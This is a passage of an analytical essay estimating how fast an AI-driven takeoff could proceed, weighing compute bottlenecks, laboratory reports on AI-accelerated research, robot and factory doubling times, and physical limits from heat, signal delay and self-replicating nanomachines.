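Davidson's best argument is that the computing needed for each experiment can fall as software improves. A company that learns to train the same model with half the computing can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Each software advance therefore provides both more researchers and more experiments for them to run. Because both inputs to the formula grow together, labour never greatly outgrows experiments, and the cap no longer matters, whatever the value of ρ.

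But this applies to experiments on models of a fixed ability. If researchers can learn what they need only from models close in size to the best one, the supply of useful experiments may not grow. Suppose a company's chips allow ten experiments, each a tenth the size of its largest training run. If its software becomes twice as efficient, both the experiments and the largest run become twice as powerful, so the company can still run only ten experiments at a tenth of the largest run's size.

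Davidson answers that the number of large experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is fairly strong evidence against the extreme case in which extra researchers add nothing. But the number of researchers and the size of the largest models both grew quickly in the same years, and either could have made up for the missing experiments. In an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, the largest models would largely stop growing.

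Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that two of the improvements they measured saved a much larger share of the computing in large training runs than in small ones. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a better rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's group put the gain in training efficiency at about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for frontier models. Over ten years, those rates would multiply efficiency by about 58 for small models and by more than 9,000 for frontier models.

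This weakens the case for small tests in two ways. An AI that tries a thousand ideas on small models may discard the best ones because their advantage appears only in larger models. And even if it finds a good idea, it may not benefit much if its computing power can't grow. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could slow both the discovery and the use of better algorithms.

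Many models assume that an AI's capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of its algorithms and *T* is its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is instead the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further, even to a million, adds nothing unless *T* also increases.

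But they also suggest another explanation. Companies expected to have much more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale and little reason to look for ones suited to a fixed computing budget. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have the opposite incentive, and nobody knows how many such algorithms exist. The historical record therefore makes a compute bottleneck more likely, but we can't use it to judge how severe the bottleneck would be.

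Some new models of an intelligence explosion leave out limits on computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that let AI do more research per chip from improvements that reduce the share of tasks only humans can do. Its conditions for an explosion concern only the replacement of human thinking by AI, and it explicitly excludes shortages of computing power for training or experiments. A model like this may show that an explosion is possible if chips are no obstacle, but it can't establish whether a shortage of chips would prevent one.

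In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith summarizes a more optimistic argument from the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI systems could not add reliably in 2023 but are now claimed to have solved a famous open problem in 88 hours of work. He thinks persistence and great skill could uncover many easy gains in AI research too. The comparison fits the parts of AI research that a program can check quickly, such as making existing code run faster. It fits new training methods less well, because testing one can require training a large model, which checking a proof does not.

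### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI currently helps to produce the next. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In the simplest version of their analysis, this happens only if the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

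The first number is the return to research, which is set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. The second is how much research effort increases when AI gets better. The third is how much better AI gets when algorithms become more efficient, estimated at 6.5 using Epoch's Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. For the three numbers to multiply to at least 1, the second must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that AI that scores one point higher on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

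For comparison, the researchers looked at the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of this period, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, a figure the researchers consider very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, or roughly three-fifths of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

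Nine percent may also be too high because labour is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues note that speeding up people's work therefore raises research output by a smaller factor. If labour's weight is one-third, making staff four times faster raises total research effort by only about 1.6 times, or 3 percent per point. The feedback would then have to be about five times stronger. Naam estimates roughly five to ten times in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

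These estimates describe the recent past, and the feedback may be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point has risen, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. This suggests AI labour had become much more valuable to OpenAI. It also means AI labour has started to compete seriously with experiments for chips, although its share may still be small.

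Crossing the threshold once would not guarantee that progress kept accelerating. Amdahl's law applies here too. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the computing in a training run, the run will always need at least half as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, so such spurts seem quite likely.

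### What the laboratories report

Most of the data come from the AI companies themselves, and each company measures something different. Anthropic said in a post on the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role. Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the tasks in Anthropic's chart but completed none entirely on its own.

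Leading a quarter of the work does not necessarily make it much faster. In documents published with its models that autumn, Anthropic either estimated that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two or gave only a lower bound. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the estimate was at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for a later Haiku model.

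METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside study of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, after spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was higher than Anthropic's estimate of 1.7 because METR included new, unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3 after allowing for other uncertainties.

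METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. If this is right, it counts against the very lowest caps. Suppose software and computing had each contributed half of the earlier progress. If computing's contribution stayed the same, software must have improved about 2.8 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast, even though AI had not yet taken over the research. However, Anthropic's supply of chips kept growing throughout, so the study shows that AI can speed up research while computing grows, but not what would happen if that growth stopped.

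METR saw no evidence that bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae adds that METR's understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study and that it had no confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and Mowshowitz reports that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which may be a good reason to withhold them.

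The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. According to Noahpinion, they also found that each unit of progress has become more expensive, as we would expect if ideas are getting harder to find. METR itself acknowledged that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate the improvement because its tasks are easy to check.

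Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls. Users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A bottleneck could explain the gap between 12 and 1.9, but so could people's tendency to overestimate how much their tools help them.

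Naam used OpenAI's figures to estimate how long a task AI can complete alone. The company published the data in September 2026, covering real research tasks sorted by how long each would take a person. Its models succeeded without help in 86 percent of tasks that would take under 15 minutes, and Naam estimated that their success rate was 80 percent for tasks of about 15 minutes. July's results were close to the average for the whole period since January. In METR's tests, which use tasks with clear right answers, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about three hours.

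An update in November changed little. Naam puts OpenAI's figure at about 16 minutes after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and Google's at about nine. He acknowledges that the comparison with METR's tests is imperfect, since METR times a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. But that difference in speed doesn't explain the full gap, which he puts at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

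Reliability matters a great deal in unsupervised research. If a project needs ten successive steps and an AI completes each with 80 percent probability, it finishes the project only about 11 percent of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. On this evidence, AI wasn't yet close to supplying the millions of independent researchers that an explosion requires. The evidence is compatible with METR's finding, because an assistant that often needs correction can still make a research team considerably faster.

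Laboratories have not yet tested the strongest form of the compute bottleneck, which would appear only once research labour was abundant but chips were scarce. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could directly measure how well labour substitutes for computing by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. No public figure yet exists even for the share of a laboratory's research spending that goes to running AI researchers.

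## How fast factories and robots could multiply

If a software takeoff runs short of computing power, it can continue only as fast as factories can make more chips. A superintelligence trying to change the physical world has the same problem on a larger scale, because it also needs mines, robots and power stations. How long this takes depends mainly on how quickly a set of machines can produce another set like itself.

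At present, the supply of workers limits that process. A country that builds twice as many factories can't run them without more people. If AI and robots did all the work, factories could make their own workers too, and each round of building would leave more capacity for the next. Growth might then accelerate, in what researchers call an *industrial explosion*.

### Twenty doublings

A millionfold expansion takes about twenty doublings, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Twenty doublings would raise that to nearly 17 billion a year, or about two for every person alive.

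At one doubling a year, the expansion takes 20 years, and at one a month it takes 20 months. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, and at that rate the expansion would take under seven hours. To finish within Vinge's 100 hours, production would have to double every five hours.

| What grows | Doubling time | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| World economy at 3 percent a year | 23 years | 470 years |
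| China's economy at 10 percent a year | 7.3 years | 145 years |
| American fighter plane output, Second World War | 8 months | 13 years |
| American tank output, Second World War | 5.5 months | 9 years |
| Rats | 6 weeks | 2.3 years |
| Fruit flies | 1.2 days | 24 days |
| Pace needed for a hard takeoff | 5 hours | 100 hours |
| Fastest algae and related bacteria | About 2 hours | 40 hours |
| *E. coli* | 20 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

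The wartime rates come from Denain and Rivière. The animal rates come from Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), and the algae rate comes from Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Only microbes multiply fast enough for a hard takeoff, and fruit flies are nearly six times too slow. Even an economy that doubled every week would grow by only about half in 100 hours.

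The human examples also make sustained growth look easier than it is. China grew at close to 10 percent a year for about three decades, but it was adopting technology that richer countries already had. American output of planes and tanks could grow much faster than the economy as a whole because car makers converted their plants to build weapons, but a whole economy has no outside factories to convert. Synthetic rubber, which the United States had to start making from almost nothing, took four years even with wartime urgency and government money.

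### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson estimated a much shorter doubling time from economic history. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he modeled estimates of world output over two million years as a few periods of steady growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth became about 246 times faster with the move to farming and 144 times faster with the move to industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days.

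Hanson returned to the idea in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008). If the economy now doubles every 15 years, the shift from farming to industry made it grow about 60 times faster, and another speedup of that size would make it double every three months. Hanson concluded that the economy might eventually double quarterly or even weekly. He thought the most likely cause was machines that could replace most human workers, because an economy could then manufacture labour.

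This is weak evidence, because it rests on only two transitions, and nobody measured output in the Stone Age. The predicted doubling time also ranges from a couple of weeks to three months, depending on how one dates and measures industrial growth. In Hanson's data, output grew only a few hundredfold, or about eight doublings, in each mode before the next one began, so a millionfold expansion within a single mode would be new. The pattern is still a reason to doubt that growth of a few percent a year is a natural limit, since a forecast made in 1600 from the previous thousand years would have been far too low.

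### Human workers under AI direction

Davidson and Hadshar asked how such growth might happen, in a paper they describe as a rough research note, and divided the industrial explosion into three stages. They expect it to start after the intelligence explosion, because AI companies have far more data on office work than on physical work. They also expect it to go more slowly, because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI at once but would need years to make millions of robots.

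In the first stage, *AI-directed human labour*, people still do the physical work while AI systems tell them how. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and correct them as they work. It could also plan the work of whole factories and coordinate thousands of people on one project. This stage needs no new robots, so it could begin soon after AI became good enough at thinking.

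Davidson and Hadshar estimate the increase in physical output by multiplying three gains. Good direction makes the average worker about twice as productive, which is roughly as productive as the best workers are now. Better management makes the average firm about three times as productive. People who lose office jobs to AI move into manual work, which doubles the number of manual workers. The product is twelve, which they round to about ten. In a summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, they say this tenfold increase could happen within a few years. At 3 percent annual growth, the same increase takes 78 years.

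Tenfold seems too high for such a short period. The gains from better workers and better firms probably overlap, because some firms do well by hiring the best workers. Binder also estimates a much smaller gain from better management. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he cites official data showing that plants near the top of an American industry produce roughly 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. He thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap, since the rest reflects things like location and prices. That would raise output by something like 15 percent, whereas Davidson and Hadshar assume that better management would triple it. And unless firms waste much less, making ten times as many cars would require nearly ten times as much steel and electricity.

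### Robots that build robots

The second stage begins when robots can do every physical job, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar picture a collection of factories in which some machines make parts for the machines that make others, so that the whole collection can reproduce without any single machine having to copy itself. They estimate its doubling time in two ways, assuming present physical technology but plenty of cheap AI to run it.

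One method compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value took the form of new equipment, it would match the existing stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four, but the time needed to build complicated factories would lengthen it somewhat. Their final estimate is a year or less.

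The other method estimates how long a robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much, and directing it well doubles that, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But to double the number of robots in five months, builders would have to complete new factories in weeks, at enormous cost. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one to two years, then cut it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

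They are right to trust the comparison of factory output with factory value more, because the owner of a robot that has earned $100,000 can buy another only if some factory has the capacity to build it. For comparison, the world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

A constant doubling time of one year would give steady growth. The growth becomes an explosion if robots get cheaper as factories make more of them, because the same factories can then produce more robots. In many industries, costs fall by a fairly regular amount each time cumulative production doubles. Judging from these records, Davidson and Hadshar expect between one and five doublings of the robot population before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, the range has these results:

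| Doublings before growth becomes twice as fast | Time for twenty doublings | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.4 years | 6.5 weeks |
| 3 | 5.9 years | 6 days |
| 1 | 2 years | 1 minute |

No factory could move steel across its floor and make a robot out of it in one minute, so the bottom row mostly shows that the pattern has to fail somewhere. When Davidson and Hadshar extend the pattern over a billionfold increase in robots, the most aggressive assumption gives a doubling time of less than a second. They don't believe that number, and take days or weeks as the limit. The middle row is more plausible, and it still leaves nearly six years between the first self-reproducing factories and a millionfold expansion.

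Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* and argue that recursive self-improvement is a stronger prospect in physical industry than in software. Software on a fixed stock of chips improves only if researchers keep finding new ideas, while factories that can copy themselves keep growing exponentially without new ideas. The industrial loop is slower but less likely to stall, at least until it runs short of energy or materials.

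### The whole supply chain

An average for manufacturing can hide a shortage in one industry. Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tried to avoid this by using the American government's input-output tables, which record what about 400 industries buy from one another. A steel mill, for example, needs machinery, and the firm that makes the machinery needs steel. He combined the tables with data on how much equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out, which let him calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything. Economists call this the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

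In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that robots costing $30,000 each replace human workers but that production methods stay the same. Allowing for harder mining, a move away from fossil fuels and construction delays, he finds that the economy takes between nine months and 1.2 years to double, depending on how many hours a week its plants run. If people consume part of the output, the range becomes 1.2 to 2.2 years. The result does not depend much on cheap robots. Before he includes mining and delays, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at present working hours.

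Redesigning production could shorten the doubling time. A factory without people needs no offices, payroll department or driver's cabs. A machine that lasts thirty years is a bad investment in an economy that doubles every year, so builders would use cheaper ones that wear out sooner. Some older methods would also become economical again when robot labour costs almost nothing. Binder finds that the American economy's capacity to reproduce its own equipment has more than halved since 1947, because firms replaced workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill, for example, used many more workers but less equipment per ton of steel. With changes of this kind, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months using current or past methods.

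Delays become more important as growth speeds up. Let *a* be the rate at which equipment would reproduce itself if new machines started work at once, *L* the delay before they start, and *g* the growth rate that results. Binder shows that

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

The last factor is there because the machines starting work today come from the smaller economy that existed when their construction began. The faster the economy grows, the smaller it was then compared with today. The table shows the effect of a six-month delay.

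| Output per year as a multiple of existing equipment (*a*) | Doubling time without a delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 3 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 6 weeks |

Factories that are a hundred times as productive multiply only about eight times as fast if they still take as long to build. This counts against Davidson and Hadshar's assumption that halving the cost of robots doubles their growth rate, since a factory can become much cheaper without becoming quicker to build. A hard takeoff is even more sensitive to delays. In an economy that doubles every five hours, output grows about 28-fold in a day. If new machines took a day to start work, each existing machine would have to make a copy of itself about every 16 minutes to keep up that pace.

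### Starting from the present economy

Binder's growth rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of the right industries, unlike today's. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of American output but 17 percent of output in his fastest-growing economy. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he finds that the shortage of firms making capital goods would slow growth for the first few years. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. The first doubling, one of twenty, would therefore take about 350 times as long as Vinge's entire hard takeoff, even starting from AI that can already do everything people can.

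Binder's estimate also casts doubt on Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. If doubling the electricity supply takes about four years even with full automation, it's hard to see how people working under AI direction could produce ten times as much of everything in a similar period. Binder holds production methods fixed, so better methods would shorten his estimate, but probably not by enough to reconcile the two.

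Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI studied robot manufacturing more closely, assuming that ordinary engineers and managers would run the expansion. Output of humanoid robots has recently doubled every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Output of robotic arms, a mature product with about 570,000 made a year, takes about eight years to double.

They then supposed that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when manufacturers might be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. After that, a shortage of factories would limit production much more than a shortage of money. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if the owner hurries, and usually two years or more elsewhere, though an American car plant can switch to a new product in six to ten months. To make ten million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need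 about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Most components of humanoid robots are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The entire current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Gear makers can expand much more easily than chip makers because their work needs no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible if gear makers expand aggressively.

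Five to ten million robots a year would mean output had doubled about every six to eight months for three years. So Davidson and Hadshar's doubling time of about one year is reasonable for a young industry, even before robots help to build robots. But a young industry can take workers, steel and factory space from older ones. Billions of people do physical work, and going from ten million robots a year to a billion would take almost seven more doublings. By then robot makers would be competing with much of the rest of the economy for materials.

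Some of Binder's readers doubt that the expansion would happen. One, who reposted Fin Moorhouse's (2026) interview with him, wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because an input-output table can't show whether governments would permit such growth or whether owners would reinvest the output. Binder thinks competition would push governments to permit it and owners to reinvest, because a country that stops building falls behind one that continues. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, someone asked who would buy a new car every other day. Others answered that governments could be the buyers, because in an arms race they could use almost any amount of production.

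### Bacteria, flies and factories

In Davidson and Hadshar's third stage, the tiny machines of molecular nanotechnology replace robot factories. They expect smaller machines to reproduce faster, partly because a small object has more surface for its weight and can take in material more quickly. They base their upper limit on how fast living things reproduce. Because they doubt that bacteria, which multiply extremely fast, could go on to build complicated machines, they look at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in about a day and rat populations in about six weeks, which suggests to them that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

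Biology proves that matter can copy itself this fast, but it is weaker evidence about industry because a cell has an easier job than a factory. *E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes only in a rich broth that already contains the building blocks of its proteins. Given just sugar and salts, it has to make those building blocks itself and takes about an hour. It also makes nearly all its working parts by one method, joining the same twenty amino acids in different orders. Its ingredients drift into place through warm water, over distances of about a thousandth of a millimetre.

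A robot factory needs steel from furnaces at around 1,500 °C, extremely pure silicon, magnets, glass and lubricants. Separate industries make these materials, often on different continents. Flies also produce only more flies. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that artificial replicators might multiply for a while and then switch to building complex machines, perhaps on an AI's instructions, but they concede that a fruit fly can't do this because nobody can program a fly's brain. So the fly shows how fast a brain and body can reproduce, but not how fast a general-purpose manufacturer can.

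Inputs that the machines cannot supply themselves matter more with every doubling. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, a machine economy could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and that someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. But twentyfold growth is only 4.3 doublings. To grow a millionfold from a fixed outside supply, the factories could import no more than about one millionth of what they needed. Almost complete self-sufficiency would therefore sustain an industrial explosion for only its first few years.

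Engineers could also make the factory's job easier by designing systems that don't need all the materials and parts industry uses today. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out what a solar power system might look like if its designers cared only about how quickly it could reproduce. They would replace glass panels that last 25 years with a thin plastic film that lasts one year and rolls out across the ground. They would use ordinary silicon in the power converters, even though it requires a much heavier iron core, because crystals of the better material, silicon carbide, grow too slowly. After allowing for the factories and the transport of materials, Binder estimates that the power system could double in ten days to a month.

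This is good support for the reply that designers can simplify, though it requires solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale. It also covers only energy, and Binder warns that robots and silicon chips need longer supply chains and may hold growth back more. He notes that algae double in a couple of hours but can't generate electricity, support large structures or carry power over a distance. Even for nanotechnology that does all its work locally, the shortest doubling time he says he can't rule out is several days, again for energy production alone.

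An engineer who commented on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* proposed making everything smaller. In a machine tool a fifth of the usual size, the moving parts travel a fifth as far, so the tool finishes a (much smaller) part in about a fifth of the time. He estimates that a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks. It would mostly copy itself and only later build full-sized equipment. He admits that ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way, and a chip plant already works at the nanometre scale. The idea could help with gears and frames, but probably not with the most difficult components.

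### What companies are building now

Computers for AI are multiplying faster than most other large physical things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months, while their cost and power use had doubled every year. In March 2025 the largest was xAI's Colossus, which cost about $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If the trends continue, the leading machine of June 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

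So far, the growth has continued. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. If the figures are comparable, the largest site roughly tripled in eighteen months, doubling every eleven months. That is close to the pace that Davidson, Hadshar and Binder expect from a fully automated economy, and human workers achieved it. But AI companies got much of this growth by buying a larger share of the world's chips, electricity and building crews, much as wartime plane makers took over car plants. They can't keep increasing their share for ten doublings, let alone twenty.

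After that, more AI computers will require more chip plants. The chip maker TSMC started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. If an AI company ordered a similar plant on the first day of a nine-month takeoff, the takeoff would end more than two years before the plant reached volume production. Binder assumes that AI would eliminate the time spent on permits and build at the fastest speed anyone has demonstrated, but he keeps some delays he considers physical, such as the time needed for concrete to harden, for furnace linings to cure, and for a new chip plant to raise the share of its chips that work.

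Whether chips would be the main bottleneck is still an open question. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought production of the most advanced chips could plausibly hold back the whole economy, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder, who said he hadn't investigated the question in detail, replied that chip making accounts for only a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, so owners could make up for long delays by starting more plants early. His answer works better for an expansion that lasts ten years than for one that lasts months, which would leave too little time to start plants early. Another reader gave the example of computer memory, whose makers can raise prices at once when demand suddenly speeds up but need years to add plants.

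Electricity may become a problem sooner. A 9-gigawatt computer would use about as much power as nine large nuclear reactors produce, and few places could supply that much to one site. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to respond by splitting a training run among several locations. This spreads the load over more of the grid but doesn't reduce the number of power stations they need.

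## What energy, heat and distance allow

The laws of physics, unlike present engineering and institutions, bind even a superintelligence. They limit how fast signals travel, how much heat the Earth can lose and how much energy it takes to move matter.

### Distance

Light takes about 67 milliseconds to get halfway round the Earth, and signals in optical fibre, which are about a third slower, take about a tenth of a second. In 100 hours, a program in London could still send well over a million messages to the other side of the planet, waiting for a reply to each before sending the next.

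A signal from the far side of the world takes at least 67 milliseconds to arrive. If an AI thought a million times as fast as a person, that delay would seem to it like 19 hours. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, note that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, so the signal would take more than 120 million cycles. This is a good reason to keep the closely connected parts of an AI in one building, but it doesn't prevent a transition within hours.

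### Heat

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes the climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who calculated in 1961 that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, human heat production would be comparable with the energy arriving from the Sun in less than two hundred years.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts human energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times as much.

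The power that a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. To radiate 4 percent more, the Earth therefore has to become only about 1 percent hotter, measured from absolute zero. For small changes,

Δ*T* ≈ (*T*/4) × (Δ*P*/*P*)

where *P* is the power the Earth absorbs from the Sun, Δ*P* is the heat that people add, *T* is the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space (about 255 kelvin), and Δ*T* is the warming. At present Δ*T* is about 0.01 kelvin. If energy use rose a hundredfold, Δ*P* would be 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, and

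Δ*T* ≈ (255/4) × (2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.2 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1 kelvin

This estimate leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. The added heat would average about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Climate scientists expect such a doubling to cause about 3 kelvin of warming with feedbacks included.

The next table continues the calculation. The figures for 7 and 12 kelvin come from *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018), and the boiling point comes from Nachtrieb and Smith.

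| Energy use compared with today | Doublings from today | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 0.1 K |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 1 K |
| 600 times | 9.2 | 7 K |
| 1,100 times | 10.1 | 12 K |
| 22,000 times | 14.4 | Water boils |

Nachtrieb and Smith reach the last row after 67 years of growth at 15 percent a year. They assume the Earth's surface is now at 255 kelvin, which ignores the greenhouse effect. If they started from the real average of about 288 kelvin, the surface would reach the boiling point one doubling sooner.

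Heat therefore limits the size of a material transformation more than its speed. The millionfold expansion in the previous section took twenty doublings. If energy use grew in proportion, it would reach 2 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. No planet-bound economy could expand that much, at any speed, unless its machines needed far less energy for each unit of output.

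Solar power avoids part of the problem, because much of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the ground anyway. But even perfect panels covering the whole planet could supply only about 8,600 times present energy use, or about thirteen doublings. Some companies want to put data centres in orbit. Once launched, these could avoid both limits, because a satellite collects sunlight that would have missed the Earth and radiates its heat directly into space.

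### Machines that consume the biosphere

The best-known scenario for very fast material change is "gray goo", in which microscopic robots turn living things into copies of themselves. Robert Freitas, a molecular nanotechnology researcher, calculated how quickly this could happen in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He assumed a robot of about 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. The world contains about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, nearly a quarter of it carbon. If only the copying time limited them, the descendants of one robot could use up that carbon in just over two hours.

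The robots would also have to spread. Robots released at a single site and drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need more than three weeks to reach the far side of the Earth. But an attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cover the planet in about six hours, so Freitas didn't consider distance a serious obstacle.

Heat is a much bigger one. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of robots releases 100 megajoules, about as much as burning two kilograms of petrol. Once there were enough robots, they would have to copy themselves more slowly to avoid overheating their surroundings. His model gives these minimum times for the final doubling, in which the robots consume the second half of the biosphere:

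| Average temperature of the Earth | At 100 megajoules per kilogram | At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 K of warming) | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas's best-known result is that robots that warm the Earth by only about 4 kelvin would need about 20 months to finish. That figure seems to cover only the final doubling. By his rule, the whole period in which heat limits the robots lasts about twice as long, or more than three years. To finish within 100 hours, they would have to heat the planet to around 570 kelvin, which would ignite the biomass they feed on.

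The oceans could in principle absorb the heat from burning the entire biosphere, which would warm the world's land and water by only about 0.01 kelvin if spread evenly. But the robots would release the heat where they were feeding, and Freitas calculated that it would raise the temperature there by about 5,000 kelvin if none of it escaped.

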